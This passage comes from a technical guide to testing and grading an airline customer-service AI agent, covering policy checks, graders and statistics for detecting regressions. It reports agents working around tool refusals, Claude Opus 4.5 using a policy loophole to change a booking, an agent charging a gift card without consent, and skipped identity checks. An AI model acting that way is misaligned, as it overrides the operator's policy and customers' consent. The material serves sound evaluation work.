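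A tool cannot check some of the airline's rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the online shop's rules depend on the state of an order, while the airline's often depend on what the customer says. A tool can look up whether a booking has insurance, but only the conversation contains the reason for cancelling. *PolicyGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier system whose checks had no access to the chat and so could not tell whether the agent had followed the required steps in it. If the agent enters the reason, the tool cannot verify it, and under pressure the agent might enter "illness" for a customer who has changed her mind.

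| Part of the cancellation rule | Can the tool decide? | What to test with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The customer owns the reservation | Yes, once she has logged in | Whether the agent reveals details of other people's trips |
| Nothing flown, 24 hours, business class | Yes, from the booking | Whether the agent explains a refusal correctly |
| The airline cancelled the flight | Yes, if the status is current | What the agent does with stale or missing data |
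| Insurance covers the reason | Only partly | Whether the agent asks for the reason and records it accurately |
| The customer has said yes | Only with a separate confirmation button | Whether the agent lists the right details first |

A tool also can't control what the agent tells the customer. It can block a refund, but the agent may already have promised one. Sankar and colleagues tested their checks against simulated attacks on customer-service and travel agents in which the harm lay in the text of a reply. The attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checks in place and 41.0% without them. Checks can't make the agent act, either. If the agent wrongly tells an eligible customer that she can't cancel, it never calls the tool, so there is no call to block.

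New checks also create new situations to test, because the agent has to respond sensibly when a tool refuses. When refusals came without an explanation, the agents in the same study made 983 blocked calls while attempting 620 different actions, often retrying the same thing. Explanations reduced this to 719 calls and 526 actions, but agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9% of cases. In many of the other cases, the action was forbidden outright, and the right response was to tell the customer so. The airline's testers should include a customer who argues after such a refusal, and check whether the agent holds to it or looks for a workaround, such as upgrading the ticket to business class so that the tool will allow the cancellation.

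## Deciding whether a run was acceptable

To decide whether a run was acceptable, a grader can check the final state of the database, whether the agent took the required steps and avoided forbidden ones, the order of those steps, and what the agent told the customer. A run can pass one check and fail another.

### One run, four verdicts

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an example from τ-bench's airline domain. The customer, Aarav Garcia, had a business-class booking from Atlanta to Philadelphia and wanted the cheapest economy flight the next day. The agent found a connection through New York for $207 and said that the second flight left at 5 p.m., although the search result gave 11 p.m. Garcia asked for the refund on a travel certificate and agreed to the change. The tool rejected the certificate because the policy doesn't allow certificates for changes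 to a booking. The agent then repeated the call with Garcia's gift card, without asking.

| What the grader checks | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Pass | The database holds the right flights, cabin and payment method |
| Required and forbidden steps | One breach, which the tool blocked | The agent made every required call, but also tried to use a certificate |
| Order of steps | Fail | The agent used the gift card before Garcia had agreed to it |
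| What the agent said | Fail | The flight leaves at 11 p.m. |

This run got full marks on the benchmark. The wrong time would have done the most harm, since Garcia would have expected to leave New York six hours earlier. The change of payment method mattered less, because a refund to the original method, the same gift card, was acceptable under Garcia's script, although the agent couldn't see the script.

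Cao and colleagues tested three models and found that between 27% and 78% of successful runs, depending on the model and the domain, broke at least one of their six conditions. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 60% to 44% when they counted only clean runs as successes, and Mistral Large 3's fell from 40% to 9%. A language model judged whether runs broke the conditions. The researchers read all 131 airline runs it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but this check doesn't measure how many breaches the model missed.

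Such figures depend heavily on which rules are counted. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks traces against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 broke at least one rule. However, the most common breach in that model's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the prompt forbids but few customers would mind. AgentPex also marked one agent down for telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

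The same tool found a much more serious problem in another model, o4-mini, which skipped a required identity check seven times. The benchmark's own success rates did not reveal this, because the three models in the study scored within four percentage points of each other. The airline should therefore sort its rules by severity before it counts breaches. It should also check for duplicates, because one mistake can break two overlapping rules and be counted as two failures.

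### Writing an ordering rule

Some of the airline's most important rules concern order. For example, the agent must confirm that a booking belongs to the customer before changing it. A tester can write this as a condition that a program checks against the trace:

*For every step j that changes booking r, there is an earlier step i that confirmed the customer's identity and ownership of booking r.*

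In symbols:

*∀ j, r: change(j, r) ⇒ ∃ i < j: confirmed(i, r)*

The letter *r* appears on both sides, so the confirmation and the change must concern the same booking. A looser rule, requiring only that some confirmation comes before any change, would pass a run in which a customer proves that she owns one reservation and the agent then changes her brother's. The tester must also define *confirmed* carefully, because looking up the booking isn't enough if the result shows another person's name.

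*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for such rules. It is based on temporal logic, a formal way of describing the order in which events must happen. The program that checks the rules always gives the same verdict on the same trace, and the same rule can grade a finished run or block a tool call during one. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), a monitor stops an airline agent from cancelling a reservation until the agent has checked whether the customer has already flown.

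Some rules can only be checked once the run is over. For example, if the agent must tell the customer when to expect a refund, no single step breaks the rule, because the agent might still do it in the next message.

A similar condition catches the fault in Garcia's run. The tester adds the payment method, *p*, and requires that the customer has agreed to that method for that booking:

*∀ j, r, p: change(j, r, p) ⇒ ∃ i < j: agreed(i, r, p)*

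Garcia agreed to the certificate, so the gift card does not meet the condition. Code can check the order, but a language model or a person has to decide whether a message such as "fine, whatever" counts as agreement, unless the airline adds a confirmation button.

A simpler approach is to save the tool calls from one good run and require every later run to match them exactly, but this fails many good runs. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a customer has seven reservations and suspects that some of them clash, so the agent has to look up all seven before it cancels any. All 7! = 5,040 lookup orders are equally good, but an exact match accepts only one. It also fails an agent that sensibly looks up a reservation twice. The ordering rule accepts all of these runs, provided that the agent confirms each reservation before cancelling it.

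Anthropic's guide to evals warns against requiring an exact sequence of steps and says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. That is good advice for flight searches but not for identity checks, because an agent that changes a booking before finding out whose it is has broken a rule even if the customer turns out to be the owner. The tester should require a particular order only where the policy requires one.

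Few teams seem to write such checks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that developers often look at traces in monitoring tools while debugging but rarely turn what they find into automated tests.

### Code, models and people as graders

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with models where code can't do the job, and using people to check the models.

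| Grader | Does well | Does badly | Suitable check at the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast, cheap and repeatable; failures are easy to trace | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; can't judge tone or meaning | Whether the refund went to the method the customer chose |
| Model | Copes with free text and many acceptable answers | Verdicts can vary; costs more than code; needs checking against people | Whether the agent explained a refusal correctly |
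| Person | Understands context and can notice a problem that no rule covers | Slow and expensive; gets tired; may disagree with colleagues | Whether an unusual promise to a stranded family was reasonable |

Code can check more of a conversation than testers might expect. Elkoussy and Perez require every name, file path and number in an agent's answer to appear in an earlier tool result. A similar rule at the airline would have caught the 5 p.m. departure, if the program could convert times from the 24-hour clock. The rule would also flag a correct total that the agent had added up itself, so the tester would need to allow for sums.

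Anthropic suggests using a separate model grader for each aspect of a run, giving each grader clear criteria, and allowing it to answer "Unknown" when the trace doesn't contain enough information. A question such as "Did the agent state the fare difference before the customer said yes?" is easier to answer consistently than "Was this good service?"

The airline then has to combine the graders' results. Anthropic favours partial credit, because an agent that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps measure progress, but a friendly tone mustn't make up for a refund to the wrong person. The airline should treat any breach of its most serious rules as a failure of the whole run and give partial credit for the rest.

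### When the test is wrong

A failed run may mean that the test is faulty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an example from τ²-bench. The benchmark's airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights. In one scenario, a customer needed to change such a booking after a death in the family. The test required the agent to refuse, but Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole.

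Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. The agent could therefore upgrade the booking to economy, change the flights and, if the customer wished, downgrade it again. In other runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this didn't count as a change. It failed the test even though it kept to the wording of the policy and found the customer a solution.

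Anthropic describes this as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. When it rewrote the policy to forbid changing a booking by any route, the model stopped using the loophole, which suggests that the model would follow the rule once the policy included it. The failed test was still useful because it revealed the loophole. An airline that wants to close the loophole should correct the policy and keep the test, while one that accepts it should change the test's expected result.

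Anthropic also corrected other faults in the airline tasks. Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original version, but 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected one, so the faulty tests had hidden a difference of about ten points. Anthropic had an interest in a correction that raised its own models' scores, but others have found problems too. On a Princeton University website, *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the older benchmark's 50 airline tasks. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the other 26, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel.

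Graders can also be too strict about details such as rounding. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

A faulty test can also pass a run by accident. In another of Cao and colleagues' cases, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new booking. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed, but it would have failed if the agent had made the booking, because the test counted any change to the database as an error.

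Testers should therefore read the trace of a failed run before they change the agent, and they should read some of the passes too.

### How well model graders agree with people

AI safety institutes and government bodies from several countries compared model graders with people in a joint exercise on agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models graded the results, and people in the participating countries reviewed the results in their own languages. One grader disagreed with the people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the graders were too lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The participants concluded that model graders can't yet reliably replace people in judging agents' traces.

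The exercise compared only two graders, without naming them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six grading methods, each with five models, on 931 traces of agents operating phone apps. Between two and four people labelled each trace as a success or a failure. Pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. The graders' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

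The best graders therefore agreed with the final labels about as much as the people agreed with one another, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. A simple method that showed the model the task, the actions and a sample of screenshots did about as well as more elaborate ones. Changing the model a method used shifted its accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points.

The choice of grading model also changed the kind of mistake. Among runs that nearly all the methods got wrong, 30 of the 48 errors with GPT-5-mini were successes that it had rejected, often because it relied too much on the last screen. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 errors were failures that it had accepted, often ones in which the agent had ignored a condition or finished only part of the task. An airline that switched from GPT-5-mini to Qwen2.5-VL-72B might see its pass rate rise without any change to its agent.

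The wording of the criteria probably matters too. *iPrefBench* (2026), another test of phone agents, gave its grader specific criteria for each task and found that the grader agreed with people on 97 of 100 traces. Only one person labelled each trace, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed. Still, the result is far better than that of the joint exercise, where participants had to answer the much vaguer question of whether an agent had behaved safely.

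A grader can also detect a fault but have no way to report it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee chain in Singapore. Human review found 23 separate defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged nothing. In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the basket or in how the agent confirmed orders. It filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the only other categories it could score were intent and personalisation. Its scores also had no effect on whether a conversation passed, because only crashes and a few fixed checks could fail one.

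This is one company's product, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases. But the mistake would be easy to repeat. For example, if the airline's grader scores only politeness and helpfulness, it has no score for a cancellation without consent.

People aren't perfect graders either. In the same study, two people independently read 80 conversations and agreed on whether there was a defect in 90% of them. Because defects were rare, the two readers would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of their disagreements arose because one of them had missed a real defect.

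### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the airline knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the failure rate that the grader reports. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. The flagged runs are a mixture of bad runs that the grader caught and good runs that it wrongly flagged:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

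Solving for the true rate gives:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. Suppose the airline's grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 8% of runs. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. In 1,000 runs, the numbers would be roughly:

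| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad runs | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Good runs | 48 | 917 | 965 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

So most of the flags are false alarms, even though the grader is right about 95% of the time. The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. If only 1% of runs are bad, the grader flags 9 of the 10 bad runs in every 1,000, along with about 50 of the 990 good ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. Rarity is one reason to read a figure such as AgenTest's 82.6% precision together with the share of runs that were bad, though it doesn't explain every poor result.

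The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 1.2%, and if it were 0.97, the rate would be 5.7%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. If the airline estimated the grader's error rates from 100 good and 100 bad runs, the margin of error on its 3.5% would be about 5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anything from zero to nearly 9%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the grader's specificity, so the airline would gain more by labelling extra good runs than extra bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten runs of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

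When failures are rare, having people read every flagged run often takes less work. In the example, they would read 80 traces and confirm 32 failures. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity gives 32 ÷ 0.90, or about 36 bad runs in 1,000. False alarms no longer affect the estimate, but the airline still has to find out what share of bad runs the grader misses.

No formula can correct the results of a grader that flags nothing, like the check on the coffee agent. With a specificity of 0.95, any observed rate below 5% gives a negative corrected rate. This usually means that the specificity estimate is wrong for these runs or that the grader flagged unusually few of them by chance. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

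Comparing two versions of an agent is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader may judge one model's answers much more accurately than another's. In a test on biology questions, applying one set of error rates to both models made the better one look worse, with apparently high confidence. Suppose the airline's new agent writes such reassuring replies that the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The true failure rate stays at 3.5%, but the corrected rate, still calculated with the old sensitivity, falls to about 2.3%, so the airline would wrongly conclude that it had removed a third of its failures.

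### Calibrating a grader

To calibrate a model grader, the airline needs a set of runs that people have already judged:

1. Write one question for each rule, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers. Include borderline examples, and decide which answers fail the run.
2. Collect about 200 traces to start with, mostly a random sample of recent runs. If these contain too few failures, add known bad runs or plant faults in good ones, for instance by changing a departure time. Report the results for planted faults separately, since they may be easier to spot than real ones.
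3. Have at least two people label every trace without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 traces in this way, using exactly the information that the grader had. If people can't agree on a trace, clarify the rule before blaming the grader.
4. Use half of the traces to improve the grader's instructions. Measure sensitivity and specificity on the other half, separately for each serious rule, and report the uncertainty. Then check that a failing answer actually fails the run.
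5. Pin the version of the grader's model, and record it with every result.
6. When that model changes, run the old and new graders on the same labelled traces. Read every trace on which they disagree, and measure both error rates again. Before comparing new results with old ones, use the new grader to regrade the saved traces from the earlier version of the agent.
7. When the agent changes substantially, label a fresh sample of its runs, including some that the grader passed, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

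## Telling a real regression from chance

Suppose the airline's old agent passed 186 of its 200 scenarios and the new version passes 182. The new version may be worse, or it may be just as good and have scored lower by chance. To tell which, the airline needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

### How much scores vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in coding agents. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 traces. Although nothing changed between the ten runs of a combination, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, a gap at least as large as many published improvements.

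Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task. Most runs diverged within the first 1% of the trace, so a small difference had most of the run to grow. Temperature zero also cut one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

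The computers that run the test add to the noise. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic tested a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It used the same model and harness under six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest one.

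Some of this gap came from crashes, since the share of tasks with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. But giving the agent up to three times the specified resources barely changed its score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages, so the test became easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends doubting any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

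The airline's agent needs little memory, but its tools may time out on a busy evening. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, although it has not measured the effect. The airline should therefore alternate runs of the old and new versions on the same machines, so that a slow hour affects both equally. Comparing the new version with last week's score of 186 would not control for this.

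### Passing once and passing every time

Two measures describe how an agent does over several attempts. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is known as pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k. For an agent that passes a scenario 75% of the time, they soon move far apart:

| Attempts | At least one passes (pass@k) | All pass (pass^k) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
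| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 6% |

A programmer who can test several proposed fixes and keep the best may care most about pass@k. The airline should look at pass^k, because a correct second attempt doesn't help a customer whose flight the agent has wrongly cancelled.

These figures apply to a single scenario, and a team can't calculate the figure for a whole suite by raising its average pass rate to a power. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If every task had that same chance, the agent would solve only 0.5% of them five times in a row. It actually solved 15.5% of them five times in a row, because it solved some tasks nearly every time. For the same reason, it solved only 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, when equal chances would have given 88%.

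The airline should therefore calculate pass^k for each scenario and then average the results. If the agent passes 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only passes, so the estimated chance of three passes in a row is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%.

Reporting only the best run hides this kind of unreliability. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task on which two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one could not repeat it. On another task, the same agent scored zero in one run and completed a whole stage in another.

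### Why "everything must pass" is a bad release rule

Teams that test conventional software often refuse to release a version until every test passes. Suppose the airline adopts this rule, and its agent passes each of the 200 scenarios 99% of the time. The chance that all 200 pass together is

*0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13*

The rule would block this agent in 87% of suite runs, even if nobody had changed anything. The agent would pass 95% of suite runs only if it failed each scenario no more than about once in 3,900 runs. By the rule of three, the airline would need nearly 12,000 runs of each scenario without a failure to confirm such a low rate.

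Staff would probably rerun the failed scenarios until they passed, which is worse than having no rule. A scenario whose pass rate has dropped from 99% to 50% has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three runs, so the reruns would hide the kind of regression the suite is meant to find.

A better rule sets a minimum pass rate or a maximum fall from the previous version. The most serious breaches need separate treatment. If the agent sends a refund to a stranger in one run out of 2,000, somebody should read the trace and fix the cause, even if the old version did the same. That run shows that the agent can make the mistake, but it is very weak evidence that the agent has become worse.

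### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old agent passes 90% of runs, and the airline wants to notice if a new version passes only 80%. The airline accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is still 90%, and wants a 90% chance (the test's power) of detecting a drop to 80%.

When the airline runs the new version *n* times, the share that pass will vary around the true rate *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The airline picks a cut-off and raises the alarm if the share falls below it. To keep false alarms to 5%, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard errors below 90%. To catch 90% of real falls, it must also lie 1.282 standard errors above 80%. The ten-point gap has to be wide enough for both distances:

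*0.10 = 1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)*

Solving this gives *n* ≈ 101 and a cut-off of about 85%, so the airline needs about 100 runs if it already knows the old rate.

Usually it doesn't know the old rate and has to measure both versions. Each measurement then has its own error, and the two variances add up:

*n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.10² ≈ 215*

That is 215 runs of each version, or 430 altogether. *AgentAssay* estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs between $5 and $15, which would make this one comparison cost between about $2,000 and $6,500. The airline's conversations are probably much cheaper. The same formulas give approximate figures for other falls:

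| Fall to detect | Runs if the old rate is known | Runs per version if both are measured |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% to 50% | 9 | 19 |
| 90% to 80% | 100 | 215 |
| 90% to 85% | 360 | 750 |
| 99% to 98% | 1,200 | 2,500 |

Large falls take few runs to detect, so the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends can be enough for a new agent, but detecting a fall half as large takes three or four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change in a typical coding agent from their study would take nine runs of the whole suite, or 4,500 traces, per version. They used slightly different error rates, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power.

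*AgentAssay* adds a condition that undermines this calculation. It reports a regression only if the observed fall is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall the team wants to detect. If the true fall is exactly ten points, chance will make the observed fall smaller than that about half the time. The power is therefore about 50%, although *AgentAssay* claims to prove that it stays at 90%. The airline could leave out the extra condition and require only significance, which takes an observed fall of nearly 6 points with 215 runs of each version.

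### Repeating scenarios and adding new ones

Running 30 scenarios ten times each costs about as much as running 300 scenarios once each, but it gives less information about how the agent behaves in other situations. How much less depends on where the errors come from.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Repeating the questions reduces only the prediction noise. With *N* scenarios run *K* times each, the variance of the average score is

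*(variation between scenarios + variation between runs / K) / N*

Suppose the airline's agent always passes 80% of all the scenarios it might meet and passes the other 20% half the time, for an average of 90%. The variation between scenarios is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, and the variation between runs is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The formula then gives these margins of error:

| Test | Total runs | 95% margin of error |
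|---|---:|---:|
| 30 scenarios, once each | 30 | ±10.7 points |
| 30 scenarios, 10 times each | 300 | ±7.6 points |
| 30 scenarios, 1,000 times each | 30,000 | ±7.2 points |
| 300 scenarios, once each | 300 | ±3.4 points |

Going from 10 repeats to 1,000 improves the estimate by less than half a point.

Repeats are much more useful for comparing two versions. If both versions face the same scenarios, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the data noise cancels out. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If each model answers each problem once and the analysis ignores that the problems were the same, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between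 2 and 4.

In most of the benchmarks Wang examined, prediction noise was the larger of the two in such paired comparisons, so averaging over repeats removed most of the error. The data come from questions with right and wrong answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, so the finding may not carry over to customer service. But the airline can reasonably repeat a fixed set of scenarios to judge a change, and add new ones to learn how well the agent performs in general.

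### Testing many scenarios at once

An overall average can hide a serious fall in a few scenarios. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for such falls in upgrades between three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 questions, 50 times each, to test graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following. They counted a question as reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant.

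Xu and Wu compared three upgrades on three subjects, and the average score rose in six of the nine comparisons. Even in those six, the upgraded model did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu had chosen benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, so this share would probably be lower in a suite that the agent nearly always passes.

A single run per question was a poor way to find these regressions. Picking one answer per question at random from each model showed 175 changes from right to wrong across the nine comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and in 8 cases the new model had become reliably better. The single runs missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

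The size of the drop also depended on the scoring method. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict formatting rules, but by only 0.04 points when the grader allowed small formatting differences. The stricter result is the relevant one if the airline's software reads the agent's output automatically, but a customer reading a chat message would probably not notice such differences.

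However, testing each scenario separately makes a false alarm more likely overall. Suppose the airline compares the two versions on 50 scenarios and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If nothing has changed, it should still expect 2.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The Bonferroni correction, which Tuan and Sanyal used, would solve this, but *AgentAssay* uses the slightly less strict Holm correction. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 50, the next with 0.05 ÷ 49, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Xu and Wu use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 1 × 0.05 ÷ 50, the next with 2 × 0.05 ÷ 50, and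 so on, and flags everything up to the last one that is within its threshold.

For example, suppose the three smallest *p*-values are 0.0004, 0.0015 and 0.0028, and the rest are above 0.05. Holm flags only one scenario, because 0.0015 is larger than 0.05 ÷ 49. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three. Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice when a person will read the traces of every flagged scenario, since an occasional false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Holm is more suitable if a flag automatically blocks a release.

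Either correction makes real regressions harder to detect. At Holm's strictest limit, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 478 runs of each version instead of 215, or nearly 48,000 runs for 50 scenarios. The airline could instead sort the scenarios into five groups, such as cancellations and baggage, and test the average of each group, which takes about 3,300 runs in total. But if one scenario in a group of ten drops from 90% to 50%, the group's average falls by only 4 points, so the test may miss it. Rules that protect customers from serious harm should therefore keep their own tests.

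### Three verdicts

With so much noise, test results are sometimes too uncertain to pass or fail an agent. *AgentAssay* therefore has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate and compares it with the team's minimum. The agent passes if the whole interval is above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

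Suppose the airline requires a pass rate of 85%. If 45 of 50 runs pass, the observed rate is 90%, but the interval is 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 90 passes in 100 runs. After 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, so the agent passes.

If "inconclusive" is a possible result, the airline knows when to collect more runs or ask a person to decide. Without that option, staff may treat "no significant difference" as proof that nothing has gone wrong, even when the test was too small to detect a problem.

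But the airline can't add a few runs at a time and stop as soon as the result becomes significant, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. In a standard two-sided test, checking at ten evenly spaced points raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a check after every run. It compares two specific possibilities and keeps a score of the evidence for one against the other. For the airline, these are that the agent still passes 90% of runs and that it now passes 80%. The test works as follows:

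1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After a pass, add log(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = −0.118, because a pass is slightly more likely from a healthy agent.
3. After a failure, add log(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely from a regressed one.
4. If the score reaches log(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 2.89, stop and report a regression.
5. If it falls to log(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25, stop and accept the agent.
6. Otherwise, do another run.

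The limits come from the error rates that the airline has chosen, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall. One failure outweighs nearly six passes. A short test of a regressed agent might go like this:

| Runs | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---:|
| 1–4 | Four passes | −0.47 |
| 5 | Failure | 0.22 |
| 6–8 | Three passes | −0.13 |
| 9–10 | Two failures | 1.25 |
| 11–12 | Two passes | 1.02 |
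| 13 | Failure | 1.71 |
| 14 | Pass | 1.59 |
| 15–16 | Two failures | 2.98 |

The score has passed 2.89, so the airline stops after 16 runs, 6 of which failed. If every run had passed, the airline would have accepted the agent after 20.

This test needs about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the 100 or so that the fixed test needs. (*AgentAssay*'s worked example gives an average of 34 for a regressed agent, but the paper's formula gives 54.) If the true rate is about 85%, the average rises to around 80, and some tests go on much longer. The airline should therefore set a maximum number of runs and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it. *AgentAssay* suggests a maximum of 30 for routine checks, but only for detecting falls of at least 15 percentage points.

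The airline also has to put the scenarios in random order. If the 20 easiest came first, the test would accept almost any agent before it reached the hard ones. The test also assumes the old rate of 90% is correct, so a poor estimate of that rate can lead to the wrong decision.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a newer approach based on e-values, which work like the winnings from a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets on each run that the agent has become worse. If it has not, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can stop at any time, for example when the budget runs out, and can choose the next scenario based on earlier results, without raising the false alarm rate. This lets the tester follow up a suspicious result straight away.

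### What *AgentAssay* found

*AgentAssay* (March 2026) tried sequential testing on agents for online shopping, customer support and programming. The whole study used five models and 7,605 runs, and cost $227. Its main comparison, with four of the models, gave these results:

| Method | Average number of new runs | Saving in cost | Changes detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | | 0% |
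| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, with stored traces | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The 78% saving is close to a best case. Every run passed, so the sequential test reached acceptance each time after 22 runs, the minimum possible. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs. The 22 straight passes are also only modest evidence of quality, because an agent with a true failure rate of nearly 13% could plausibly produce them. The runs were very short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so they had far fewer chances to diverge than a long conversation about a cancelled flight.

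The two simpler methods scored 0% because every run passed, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. The 86% comes from behavioural fingerprints, which reduce each trace to 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, what it cost and whether it recovered from errors. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprint has changed between two sets of runs. Because this test uses more information than a pass or a fail, it can detect changes that don't affect the pass rate.

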